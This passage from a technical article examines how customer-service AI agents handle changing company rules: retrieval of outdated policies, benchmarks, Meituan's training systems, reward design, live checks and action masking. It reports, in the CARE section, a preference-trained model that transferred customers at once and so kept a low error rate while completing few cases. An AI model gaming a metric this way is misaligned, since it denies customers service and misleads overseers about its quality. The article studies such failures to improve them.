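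Sierra attributes much of the later improvement to better searching. Weaker agents search only at the start, while stronger ones search again when the conversation changes, for example when a customer mentions a medical emergency that may require a different procedure. GPT-5.5 also made fewer searches per task than GPT-5.2 (9.1 compared with 19.4) because its queries were more precise.

Thorough searching takes time. With the command line, the median turn took 6.6 seconds longer than with embedding search. That delay may be acceptable when a customer disputes a payment, but not when they ask about opening hours.

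### Outdated rules

Embedding search is bad at distinguishing between versions of the same text. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions have almost the same cosine similarity to a customer's question. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a question about one function in version 15.14.0 of the programming tool Node.js. An ordinary search returns passages from versions 14, 15 and 16, which give the function different statuses, and the model has to work out which status applies.

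Marking the old rule as invalid doesn't help if the software doesn't check the mark. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems, which store facts for an agent to look up later. Each system was loaded with a revoked company policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. In one scenario, the revoked policy let a single employee transfer up to $1,000,000 and the new one forbade it. Nine language models then chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

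None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded that the new policy had replaced the old one. One recorded it but gave the application no way to read that record. Two returned both policies and, in every scenario, ranked the revoked policy above the current one. Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The models received only the text of the policies, without dates or status, so nothing identified which one was still valid.

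One of the two, mem0, by default withheld records that already had an expiry date, and it returned revoked records only after the team changed a setting. The default helped less with ordinary text, which is how company documents usually arrive. When mem0 had to infer from such text that one policy replaced another, it added the new policy without retiring the old one.

### Rules for another place, product or date

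Two rules can look contradictory even when both are valid. The shop might allow 14 days in the United States and 30 in Canada. If the Canadian page is newer, an agent that always follows the latest document will give American customers the wrong limit.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found that many tests don't check whether newer documents mislead a model. In two existing benchmarks, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could do well by picking the newest. Their harder test includes newer pages that answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world, and unreliable pages that republish old claims under a new date.

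They also traced why models with web search failed on real questions about changing facts. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 70.1% correctly. For each wrong answer, software checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. It then reran the model with only the right documents and, if the model answered correctly, added the other documents and ran it again. For the two leading models, most errors arose after the search. They could answer from the right documents alone but went wrong when conflicting ones were present. These were general questions, but the same mixture of old, new and almost relevant text is common in company records.

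Similar products cause the same confusion. Zhao and colleagues describe a customer of a payments company who asked an agent to match earlier tax payments to the correct periods. The agent's top search result covered tax overpayments but belonged to another product. The agent opened it and a second document for the wrong product because their vocabulary matched the request.

A wrong answer of this kind can cite many documents. Wang and colleagues uploaded about 73,000 candidate documents to Google's hosted retrieval service and asked it 200 questions. When asked about a Chinese prefecture's housing targets, the service cited 35 documents but gave county figures that didn't match the prefecture's own targets. Seven of its answers with citations were entirely wrong, and these cited 13 documents on average. A supervisor therefore can't treat citations as a sign that the agent applied the right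 rule.

### Documents against trained memory

A language model trained on many return policies might answer with a familiar 30-day window even when the retrieved document gives 14 days. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how models handle such conflicts. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had reversed. Models answered each question first without a document, then with either a current or an outdated one.

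When the document was current, the four open models in this part of the study followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. Models rarely answer from memory when a single clear document contradicts it.

They also give up correct answers too easily. Among questions the models had answered correctly on their own, one outdated document led a Llama model to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, dropped 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

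Companies have good reason to instruct the model to follow company documents over what it learned in training, because training is not a reliable source of private rules. But the same instruction makes an outdated document more harmful. The model usually hasn't learned the correct version of a private rule that could counter the outdated one, so error rates could well be higher than in these experiments.

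Trained memory probably does more damage when the agent doesn't look for a document at all, as happened with early versions of T-Tech's support agent. In *τ-Knowledge*, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and many agents assume the question is about credit cards and recommend several, without searching for other accounts that also have referral programmes. Unjustified assumptions and inefficient searching made up about 23% of the failures that Shi and colleagues classified. Improving the documents won't prevent that kind of error unless the agent also searches before it answers.

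### The right document, misapplied

Even a perfect search would leave many errors. When Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents that each task required, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best success rate, 39.7%, with a pass^4 of 26.8%. Using its best search method, the same model had passed 24.7% of the tasks. Search problems therefore lowered its success rate by about 15 percentage points, but it still failed about 60% of the tasks when given the right documents.

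For example, in one task a customer asks the agent to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent must see that the two rules interact and resolve the dispute first. Many agents instead handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them. In other tasks, a customer claimed that the bank had approved all the disputes, and agents credited the money although the system still listed a dispute as under review.

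*Time Present and Time Past* also reports a much simpler misreading. A Gemini model correctly answered that a set of customs rules took effect on 5 June 2016. When given the official notice, it misread a date in the Bangla calendar and changed its answer to 2 June.

With *BizAgentBench*, published in October 2026, Zhao and colleagues combined these difficulties in 50 tasks, with 789 documents of current and superseded guidance and 601 business tools that the agent has to discover. The table gives the results for the two best of the ten models tested and for two weaker ones. The strict standard covers the process and protected records as well as the goal:

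| Model | Reached the goal | Met the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% |

GPT-6 Sol met the strict standard in all three attempts on only 40.0% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 had one attempt per task, so its consistency is unknown.

The earlier example of an account that must never drop below $20 comes from one of these tasks. After the $60 payment empties the account, a refund of $18.66 and an adjustment of $50 come in, and the agent pays a second bill of $40. The final balance is $28.66, so only the transaction history shows that the balance reached zero.

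DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash breached a reserve requirement in this way in 4 of its 150 runs. When every kind of broken rule is counted, five of its runs reached the goal but failed the strict standard. GPT-6 Sol also had five such runs in 150, Qwen3.8-27B had 14, and Claude Opus 5 had none in 50. All four models failed far more often by not reaching the goal.

Supplying the right documents raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's strict score only from 43.3% to 50.0%. When the customer instead gave all the relevant facts at the start, the score reached 70.0%. On these tasks, questioning the customer properly and remembering the answers mattered more than finding the rules. The shop's agent could retrieve the 14-day limit every time and still pay the wrong refunds if it never asked whether the item came from the clearance rail.

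### Writing down when a rule applies

Adding a publication date to each rule isn't enough to solve the problem of outdated rules. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 reversals whose exact timing they could verify. They kept the old document and the question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, which fell either before or after a newer rule replaced the document.

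Dates alone changed the models' answers only slightly. When the prompt also gave the date on which the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

For the shop, "Returns policy, updated 2025" is therefore a poor label. A better one is "Applies to orders delivered before 1 March 2026; later orders have 14 days", because the model can compare that date with the delivery date. An editor can add this in a minute, and it preserves the old rule for customers still entitled to it.

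Another option is to rank newer documents higher in the search. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on sets of one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. For example, reformatting an old help page may give it a new date even though the rule on it is outdated.

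### Filters, links and authority

A stricter method removes inapplicable rules before the search ranks anything. For each document d, the store records a start date, an end date and the regions it covers. A document stays in the search only if

start(d) ≤ t < end(d) and r is one of the regions of d

Here r is the customer's region and t is the date that counts under the company's rules. For the shop, t is the delivery date. Using the conversation date instead would apply the 14-day rule to customers who still have 30 days.

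Wang and colleagues built their system around filters of this kind. They rejected the simpler option of giving current documents a ranking bonus, because other factors can outweigh it. For example, if the old rule scores 0.86 for similarity and the new one scores 0.82 plus a bonus of 0.03, the old rule still ranks higher, by 0.86 to 0.85.

They also store the link between a rule and its replacement in a separate field, rather than adding a note such as "superseded by X" to the old text. When a new rule arrives, the software changes one link instead of recomputing the vectors for every earlier version. A field also handles partial changes better, such as a new rule that replaces the time limit but keeps the exceptions.

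On the 200 questions, their system scored 97.7 out of 100 and Google's service scored 88.1. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of the filters, because the two systems also used different models, indexes and answer formats. Google's service got zero for six empty replies and two answers without citations. Those zeros account for up to 4 of the 9.6 points and may have nothing to do with outdated rules. The company that sells the higher-scoring system wrote the questions, but it has published the answers and scores so that others can re-mark them.

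If the software extracts the wrong end date, a filter can remove the correct rule from the search, which ranking alone would not do. Wang and colleagues therefore use a field as a filter only when they are confident in its value, and otherwise use it only for ranking. If no adequate evidence remains, the system relaxes the filters one at a time in a fixed order, and if that doesn't help, it gives no conclusion. A shop would need to choose that order carefully, because relaxing the region filter could retrieve the Canadian rule for an American customer.

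Links between versions can also help a search find a rule whose wording doesn't match the question. A search that finds the old rule can follow the link to the new one, even if the new one ranks 420th. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that *VersionRAG*, which organises documents in a graph of their versions, reached 90% accuracy on its own test, against 58% for ordinary RAG.

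Dates and links don't show which of two current documents takes precedence. The legal department's policy should override a help article, even a newer one. Wang and colleagues record who issued each document and at what level of government. Shen and colleagues cite another system, ConflictRAG, which checks retrieved passages for contradictions and ranks the sources by criteria such as authority and recency. Someone in the company still has to decide the order of precedence, because it usually can't be determined from a document's text.

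As a last check, Shen and colleagues built a guard between the agent and the store that checks each record the agent reads and withholds it if it is marked as revoked or conflicts with its replacement. The guard works only if the store exposes the revocation mark or the two texts give plainly incompatible values. It would probably miss a 30-day rule that survives in the article about gifts if the search returns that article without the new policy.

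### Tests after each edit

Because a small edit can have effects far from the page that changed, the shop needs to test the agent's answers as well as proofread the document. A few requests would cover most of the failures, assuming that Canada keeps its 30 days and that clearance goods remain excluded:

| Request after the change | Right outcome | What a wrong outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| US order, delivered after 1 March, now day 20 | Refuse | An old copy is still in use |
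| US order, delivered on 20 February, now day 20 | Refund | The agent applies the new rule too early |
| Same as the first, but the customer writes "Can I send this back?" | Refuse | The search depends on the customer's wording |
| Canadian order, now day 20 | Refund | The agent uses the wrong region's rule |
| US clearance item, now day 5 | Refuse | The search misses the exception |

The tester should run each request several times. The tester should also include a few questions about unrelated rules, because new text can displace other passages from the search results.

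The tests themselves go out of date. Hu and colleagues found that 76% of the errors they examined in their benchmark's reference answers arose because the facts had changed since the answers were written. Wang and colleagues had similar problems, including expected answers drawn from superseded versions of source documents. They make a person who knows the business responsible for the questions, and use software to check that each source document still exists and is in force. The shop could similarly link each test to the rule it depends on, so that changing the limit to 14 days flags all the tests that still expect 30.

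When a test fails, Hu and colleagues' procedure can also be used to find the cause. The tester first checks whether the search returned the right rule. If it did, the tester runs the request again with only that rule in the prompt. A second failure means the model misreads the rule, and clearer wording or a stronger model may help. If the agent now succeeds, another document is misleading it, and the shop needs to find and correct, date or withdraw that document.

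## Training a model to use retrieved rules: the Meituan system

In many of the errors in the retrieval experiments, the model had retrieved the right rule but misapplied it. Meituan tried to reduce such errors by training a model on conversations in which the agent uses retrieved rules correctly. The company's engineers described the resulting system, WOWService, in October 2025. It handles after-sales service in the Meituan app, where a dispute over a late meal can involve the customer, the restaurant and the courier.

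WOWService stores the rules as text that staff can edit and trains the model to follow the rules that a search retrieves. When the search finds none, the model falls back on learned behaviour. This design is meant to avoid both retraining the model after each rule change and the heavy upkeep of a written rulebook, which is never complete for complicated services.

### Rule units and scenarios

Meituan splits its company policy into small units that don't depend on each other. It used to store the whole procedure for electronic invoices as one entry, for example, and later broke it into the smallest facts it could, so that an editor can replace one without touching the rest. Every unit must have three fields. For the shop's shorter return window, they might be:

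| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Background | The customer wants to return an order delivered on or after 1 March 2026 |
| Frequent questions | "Can I still send this back?" "How long do I have?" |
| Solution script | Accept the return up to day 14. After that, explain the limit and refuse |

The first two fields define when the unit applies, and the third tells the agent what to do.

Each unit also has a scenario tag, such as "returns", and the software retrieves every unit with that tag. This is cruder than ranking units by similarity, but it makes exceptions harder to miss. If the shop tags both the 14-day limit and the exclusion of clearance goods as "returns", the model receives both, even if the customer's message resembles only one of them. But if the software picks the wrong scenario, the model gets none of the right rules, and if an editor forgets to tag a new unit, the model never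 receives it.

WOWService therefore tries to establish the scenario early. If it has a strong signal about the likely problem, it asks the customer to confirm it. Otherwise it offers a list. Adding this step raised one of Meituan's satisfaction measures from 48.0% to 58.8%. Once the customer confirms the problem, fixed rules load the instructions for that scenario and can load others if the conversation moves to a different one.

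The model then produces its reply and any tool call as a single structured output. Meituan had previously used separate models for the two, and the agent's replies sometimes did not match its tool calls.

### The training data

The company-specific training data comes from two sources. A generator writes conversations based on rule units and includes reasoning that refers to those units. The second source is a large collection of conversations between customers and employees, which contain neither rules nor reasoning. The engineers put both into the same input format. Together they make up 60% of the fine-tuning examples, and the other 40% is general material.

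Employees don't always follow the rules, so Meituan edits their replies before training on them. Simple rules and human annotators first select conversations that satisfy the business constraints. A language model then discards retrieved units that are irrelevant to the turn. A second model checks whether the employee's reply follows the remaining units and rewrites it if necessary. For example, if an employee in an old transcript approved a return on day 20 and the search retrieves the unit with the new 14-day limit, the model rewrites the approval as a refusal. If the search finds no usable unit, the rewritten reply stays close to what the employee said.

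The model learns from this material to reason in writing about any relevant rules it receives before it replies. It also learns to skip this reasoning when it receives no relevant rules, and to answer much as an employee would have.

Meituan also found that fine-tuning on fewer than 10,000 carefully chosen examples worked as well as using the more than one million it had used before. The change cut the cost of this stage by 99% and let the team produce three or four versions of the model a week instead of one. These savings depend on an earlier stage, in which the model trained on tens of billions of tokens of customer-service text. For a company that starts from a general model, 10,000 examples would probably be less effective.

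### Scoring a reply

After fine-tuning, the engineers used reinforcement learning to improve how the model applies rules. They scored each reply with a sum of four rewards:

R_total = R_sol + R_kn + R_dlg + R_cot

R_sol is 1 if the proposed solution matches the reference answer and 0.1 otherwise. R_kn is 1 if the model cites the correct rule unit and 0.1 otherwise. R_dlg measures the wording and drops if the reply largely repeats an earlier message or if its embedding is too unlike the reference reply's. A cosine similarity of 0.9 or more gives the full score of 1, and 0.65 or less gives 0.1.

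R_cot concerns only the length of the written reasoning. It is 0.1 if the reasoning is longer than 275 units of text. If the length L is less than 60% of the reference length L_ref, it is

R_cot = max(1 − 2 × (0.6 − L/L_ref) / 0.6, 0.1)

and in all other cases it is 1.

Suppose a customer asks for the second time to return a parcel that arrived 20 days ago, and the limit is now 14 days. The reference answer is a refusal with reasoning of length 200. The table scores three possible replies, assuming that all three are worded closely enough to the reference to earn full marks for similarity. (Meituan doesn't give a formula for combining similarity and repetition, so the table multiplies them.)

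| Reply | R_sol | R_kn | R_dlg | R_cot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the 14-day unit and refuses in fresh words, after reasoning of length 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 |
| Cites the 14-day unit but approves the refund, after reasoning of length 200 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.10 |
| Cites the 14-day unit and refuses by repeating its last message, after reasoning of length 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 2.77 |

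The best reply scores highest, but the forbidden refund scores higher than the repetitive refusal. A wrong decision lowers the score by 0.9 points, the same as repeating a message. The assumption about wording is realistic, since embeddings are poor at telling such similar texts apart.

Multiplying R_sol by the sum of the other three would rank the replies correctly, with 2.67 for the first, 1.77 for the repetitive refusal and 0.30 for the forbidden refund. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), who describe a later Meituan system in *CARE*, likewise say that in future work with reinforcement learning, high scores for softer qualities must not be able to offset a broken business constraint.

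### Preference training on known errors

Meituan also collects errors from live conversations and trains on pairs of bad and corrected replies, using DPO. After each round, it retests the model on older cases to check for forgetting. The results are repair rates, meaning the share of known bad cases that the model now handles properly:

| Problem | Before the latest round | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 65.5% | 100% |
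| Failure to move the process forward | 83.4% | 100% |
| Repeated scripts | 89.5% | 98.3% |
| Invented information | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Ignoring a clear signal to compensate | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Asking for information it already has | 73.7% | 78.9% |
| Failure to clarify what the customer wants | 34.5% | 40.7% |
| Failure to offer compensation that is due | 27.8% | 29.6% |

In one of the two rows on compensation, the system's signals already include an instruction to compensate, and the model complies in about four cases out of five, but in the other it has to infer that compensation is due, and it still fails in seven cases out of ten. The weakest results are for this second task and for unclear requests. Both require the agent to detect something without being told, so preference pairs may be a poor way to teach that.

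The test sets may also be very small. Meituan doesn't give their sizes, but the percentages for unpaid compensation, 27.77% and 29.62%, match 15 and 16 cases out of 54, and those for wrong solutions match 19 and 29 out of 29. These counts are inferences, and larger multiples of them would fit equally well. If the counts are right, the round fixed one more case of unpaid compensation, and the perfect score for wrong solutions comes from 29 cases, which would make a true failure rate of 10% hard to rule out.

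### How much the rules contributed

Meituan's headline results are improvements of 27.53 and 25.51 percentage points in two measures of user satisfaction, which it doesn't define. They are the differences between the first and last rows here:

| Version of the model | Measure 1 (lower is better) | Measure 2 (higher is better) | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.9% | 27.2% | 57.4% |
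| After ordinary fine-tuning | 38.6% | 40.6% | not given |
| After self-refinement on good conversations | 28.2% | 48.2% | 45.1% |
| After self-refinement on good and bad conversations | 25.4% | 52.7% | 20.3% |

About half of each improvement came with ordinary fine-tuning. The rest came from self-refinement, in which the model trains on its own conversations. A conversation counts as good if the solution is correct, the user is satisfied and the dialogue is high-quality. When the solution is correct but the reply is repetitive or awkward, or the user is unhappy, the conversation counts as bad, and a second model rewrites the reply to form a preference pair. Meituan leaves out conversations with a wrong solution, so the model learns little at this stage about which rules it broke. The fall in repetition suggests that much of the gain came from better conversation.

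The table includes no test without the rule units and no comparison between training on the mixed data and training on conversations alone, so it can't show what the rules contributed. Wording alone can make a large difference. In another experiment, Meituan made its phone agents' replies warmer but kept the solutions the same, and the resolution rate in after-sales calls rose from 38.1% to 54.5%, with about 1,500 conversations in each group.

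The most direct test of the mixed training used one type of request from delivery riders. Accuracy was 70.83% for the baseline, 71.35% after fine-tuning and 71.88% after reinforcement learning. These figures match 136, 137 and 138 correct answers out of 192, though that count is again an inference because Meituan doesn't report the sample size. If it is right, the whole procedure produced two more correct answers, a difference that chance could easily explain. The versions with and without written reasoning scored the same at each stage.

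There is better evidence that training can help a model follow complicated instructions in general. Meituan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on business instructions with several constraints or tasks, then applied reinforcement learning. The model's average score on two benchmarks, one of them Meituan's own, rose from 64.5% to 67.0% after fine-tuning and to 72.9% after reinforcement learning, close to the 73.6% of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. But these benchmarks supply the instructions directly, so they don't test whether an agent finds the right rule or abandons an old one.

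Meituan says WOWService can adapt to new rules within minutes because staff only need to update the text. Staff could plausibly update the text that quickly, but Meituan gives no measurements of how long the agent's behaviour takes to change.

### When the search finds no rule

When WOWService's search finds no rule, the model falls back on what it learned in training. This makes the agent more useful, since no rulebook covers everything, but the same thing happens when a relevant rule exists and the search misses it.

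Suppose the shop has changed its return limit to 14 days, but the model learned from transcripts in which employees approved returns up to day 30. A customer writes on day 20 about a present from an aunt, and the software files the message under "gifts". The model therefore never receives the returns rules, and it approves the refund. If the search misses the rule for 50 of 1,000 such requests, and the model applies the old limit in 80% of those, 40 customers get a refund that the shop no longer allows. To prevent these refunds, the shop has to fix the search or retrain the model, since editing the rule again won't help.

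Behaviour learned from old conversations may also affect the model's replies when the search succeeds. To make up for incomplete rules, Meituan's prompt encourages the model to compare the retrieved text with what it learned in training and to balance the two. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that all the models tested did worse when their answers had to contradict what they had learned in training, except in tasks that required no knowledge. The models that Ahmed and colleagues tested nearly always followed a single current document, but they hadn't been trained on a company's old conversations, and their prompts didn't include instructions to weigh the document against what they had learned.

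*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a deployed customer-service system that treats missing rules as faults to repair. If the system finds no evidence that covers a question, it marks the conversation as a failed search or a gap in the company's documents, and sends the problem to be fixed. WOWService could do something similar fairly easily, because it has learned to write out its reasoning only when it has a rule. A reply without reasoning therefore probably came from the fallback. The shop could allow such replies for answering greetings or calming angry customers, but not for approving refunds.

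### Checks on live conversations

Meituan also inspects the agent's replies. Software first identifies which parts of company policy a reply involves, such as identity verification, then runs the relevant checks in order of severity. A wrongful refund ranks above a clumsy but acceptable answer. There are 36 checks in 10 categories.

The checks that run during a conversation are simple, such as searching for certain phrases or looking at which tools the agent used. Their results can go back to the model so that it reconsiders its reply, or they can trigger a circuit breaker. Slower checks run afterwards, using several language models and sometimes human annotators, and supply cases for further training.

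Meituan reports that the whole inspection system finds 93.5% of errors and that the live checks almost never raise a false alarm. But the 93.5% includes errors found after the conversation has ended, when the customer may already have the money. Meituan doesn't report what share the live checks catch. The system looks for known types of error, so it may find a smaller share of mistakes that nobody has written a check for.

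### Compensation and later training at Meituan

WOWService often failed to offer compensation that was due. Gao and colleagues, also at Meituan, worked on the opposite problem of agents giving out too many vouchers. They set a limit of vouchers in 30% of conversations and tested agents on simulated customers complaining about food deliveries. On the harder set, GPT-4.1 gave vouchers in 70.0% of conversations and Meituan's own LongCat-Flash in 93.3%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate about 2,000 selected conversations gave them in 45.0%. After reinforcement learning with a penalty for vouchers, its rate fell to 27.5% and its average satisfaction score rose from 2.15 to 3.05 out of 5.

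The penalty accounts for only part of the change. In tests on a smaller model, the voucher rate was 38.8% after training without the penalty and 30.8% after training with it. A fixed penalty lowered the rate to 24.6% but left customers less satisfied than an adjustable one did. The 30% limit applies to the average, so an agent could stay within it while giving vouchers to the wrong people. A test of whether the agent follows the company's rules would have to check each case for vouchers wrongly given or wrongly withheld.

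The CARE system is the main successor to WOWService's approach. Jiang and colleagues built it for Keeta, Meituan's delivery service in Hong Kong, Brazil and five Gulf states. It replaces GPT-5.4 with a cheaper 31-billion-parameter model that receives the current written procedures in its input. They trained the model first on GPT-5.4's conversations, then on its own mistakes over five rounds.

Before training, an outside language model looks for mistakes and tries to identify their cause. Staff correct written procedures that are wrong or ambiguous, and engineers repair faulty tools. The dialogue model trains only on errors that it caused itself.

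The causes of a failure can be hard to separate. In one conversation, a customer asked about a dessert order and explicitly rejected the older order that the agent had looked up. The procedure required the agent to ask for the right order and not reuse the old result, but the agent acknowledged the correction and then showed a card for the old order again. The lookup tool had also kept returning the old order, so the model may not have been the only cause.

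For each error by the model, software cuts the conversation just before the first wrong decision, and an outside model writes a minimal correction. The model in training then answers again from that point without seeing the correction. A frozen copy of the same model does see it, along with the diagnosis and the procedure that applied at the time, and estimates how likely each next token should be. For each token in the new answer, the loss is

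ℓ_t = max(0, Σ_v q_t(v) [log q_t(v) − log p_t(v)])

where q_t(v) is the frozen copy's probability for token v, p_t(v) is the probability from the model in training, and the sum covers the copy's 32 most likely tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one leading to the right question and one to the old order. If the copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the loss is 0.79. It falls to zero when the two agree. This is a form of context distillation, but it targets the decisions that went wrong instead of the whole policy document.

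Each training example includes the procedure that was in force at the time. In the shop's case, the data could include an approval on day 20 under the 30-day rule and a refusal on day 20 under the 14-day rule. The model can't fit both by memorising one limit, so training encourages it to use the rule in its input. This addresses the weakness in WOWService's fallback more directly than adding new transcripts would.

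The initial imitation training made the model better at completing tasks, but its rate of confirmed bad conversations on 559 simulated cases rose from 5.59% to 6.42%. After the fifth round of training, the rate was down to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The final model completed 94.1% of cases correctly, slightly fewer than GPT-5.4's 96.8%. In live use, satisfaction was about the same for both, and fully replacing GPT-5.4 cut the cost per service order by 70.5%.

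The true rate of bad cases is probably somewhat higher than 1.97%. That figure is 11 bad cases out of 559, and the team chose the final model from four variants after testing them on those same cases. The other variants had 10, 14 and 16 bad cases.

Preference training failed badly in the same setting. A model trained with DPO on the same 280 corrections learned to transfer customers to an employee in its first message. It completed only 15.1% of the cases correctly, yet its rate of bad conversations was just 1.88% because it did little that could go wrong. Training the model simply to imitate the corrections made it unusable. WOWService's better results with DPO show that the method can work in customer service, but a small set of corrections may not be enough to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

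Jiang and colleagues tested each version only on the latest procedures. They haven't measured how well a deployed model follows a rule that changes after its training, or how long it takes to get from a rule change to a tested new version. The benefit of mixing old and new procedures has therefore been argued for but not demonstrated.

*G-CAST* (2026) gives one of the few figures on how quickly developers can retrain a deployed agent, in this case an e-commerce agent whose tools and procedures keep changing. Better management of the training data and rewards cut the time from a new requirement to an accepted model from about a week to two days. A model they didn't retrain got substantially worse as requirements accumulated. Two days is fast for retraining, but a shop that changes its return window in the morning and wants the change applied that afternoon would still need the agent to follow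 the written rule.

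## Restricting which actions a learned model may choose

Training can make an agent unlikely to issue a forbidden refund, but it can't guarantee that the agent never will. To rule the refund out, ordinary code can remove it from the model's options before the agent acts. The model then chooses the next step from the remaining actions.

### The action mask

Suppose a model gives each possible action a a probability p(a). An action mask is a list, computed by code at each turn, in which m(a) is 1 if the agent may take action a and 0 if it may not. The software multiplies each probability by its entry in the mask, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

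p'(a) = m(a) p(a) / Σ_b m(b) p(b)

For example, a customer asks for a refund without giving an order number. The model assigns 0.6 to issuing the refund, 0.3 to asking for the order number and 0.1 to handing over to an employee. No order number is on record, so the code masks the refund. The other two probabilities add up to 0.4, so the probability of asking for the number rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and that of handing over rises to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

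The mask can use the same conditions as the hand-written refund flow. Once a developer changes the limit in the code to 14 days, the agent can't refund an order on day 20, even if its model learned from thousands of old approvals.

But the model itself hasn't changed. On day 20 it might assign a probability of 0.97 to the refund, 0.02 to asking for the order number again and 0.01 to explaining the new limit. With the refund masked, the agent is twice as likely to repeat its question as to explain the limit. Rescaling preserves the proportions between the remaining actions, so masking a wrong action doesn't necessarily make the right one likely. The developer can mask the repeated question too, but at least one action, such as handing over, must stay available, or the formula divides by zero.

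A mask also depends on the facts the code has. If the order record contains the wrong delivery date, the code may block a valid refund or allow an invalid one. Facts inferred by a model are even riskier. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the ABCD conversations, a wrong guess about the customer's request made the code block the correct action.

### Hybrid Code Networks

Williams, Asadi and Zweig described the classic design with an action mask in *Hybrid Code Networks* (2017), before there were agents based on large language models. They wanted to spare developers from teaching a network things that are easy to program. Sorting search results takes a few lines of code, but a network may need thousands of example conversations to learn it. They also considered some programmed constraints essential, such as requiring bank customers to log in before they can see their accounts.

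Their system alternates between code and a neural network. Software first converts the customer's message into numbers and picks out details such as names and places. The developer's code matches these details to database records, stores them and can return a mask that rules out some actions. It can also pass on facts such as whether a search found anything. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the conversation from turn to turn, assigns a probability to each action template. The software applies the mask and picks the most probable action left. More of the developer's code fills in the template, and the agent sends the reply or calls other software. The chosen action and any results feed into the next turn.

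Williams and colleagues tested this kind of restriction on conversations about finding restaurants. They wrote about 250 lines of code, including a mask that allowed the agent to recommend a restaurant only after a search had returned results. Their system, trained on 200 dialogues, performed as well as earlier learned systems trained on 1,618.

The mask's own contribution is less clear. On artificial conversations, it helped reduce the number of training dialogues needed. On conversations between people and real dialogue systems, it slightly lowered the share of correct turns, from 54.0% to 53.1% in one version and from 55.6% to 52.7% in another. All four versions still beat the best earlier system, which scored 51.1%. The test required an exact match with the recorded reply, and the recorded systems sometimes said, without searching the database, that no restaurant was available, so a mask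 that enforces sensible behaviour may lower the score.

The same paper compares its network with Microsoft's own customer-support system, which used rules written by support professionals. Williams and colleagues took that system's conversations about forgotten passwords and inaccessible accounts and judged each of its actions. They replaced the first wrong action in a conversation with the right one and discarded the rest of the conversation, since nobody could know how the customer would have responded. The rule-based system completed 64.9% of password dialogues and 42.1% of account-access dialogues without a mistake. The researchers compared the two systems by counting how often each went longer before its first mistake. By this measure, the network overtook the rules after about 30 training dialogues.

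The network had no mask in this test, so this result shows only the value of learning. Williams and colleagues saw no obvious rules to program, because any question could follow any other. The conversations were also short, averaging about two system turns, and a typical mistake was an unhelpful suggestion rather than a forbidden payment. The researchers still used the old rules to generate training conversations in which customers gave only expected answers. Adding these greatly improved performance on account access, where they had just 56 real training dialogues.

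Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train the network to place phone calls for simulated users. Removing the mask slowed training. After each update, software checked that the network still reproduced a set of example conversations and retrained it on them if it didn't. A developer who noticed an error could therefore correct it by adding an example, which partly answers Paek's complaint that learned dialogue control is hard to repair.

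### Constrained decoding

A large language model writes its tool calls one token at a time instead of picking from a short list of templates, so constrained decoding applies the mask to tokens. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how a program checks which next tokens would satisfy the constraints and sets the probability of all others to zero, so the model can choose only from those that remain.

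Manus, which makes a general-purpose AI agent, uses a state machine to mask tokens so that the model either cannot choose certain tools or must choose them. Deleting unavailable tools from the prompt instead would require reprocessing the text after the deletion, and it can confuse the model when earlier messages mention tools that are no longer listed.

A developer can also list the allowed actions in the prompt. *VAM* (2026) does this for a model learning chess and penalises the model during training for choosing a move outside the list. The model can still output a forbidden move, so a refund agent built this way would need code to reject forbidden tool calls.

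Masking tokens can produce output that is allowed but wrong. Suppose an agent can refund up to $50 and must pass larger refunds to an employee. A customer is owed $80, but the model begins a refund call anyway and writes the amount one digit at a time. The mask accepts "8" but blocks the "0" that would make it 80, so the agent refunds $8. The model's first mistake was choosing the refund tool, but the mask acted only on the amount. *AdapTrack* addresses this problem by letting the model go back and rewrite earlier text. On real examples of code that calls other software, it improved results by up to 38.93% over ordinary constrained decoding.

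### Enforcing the order of steps

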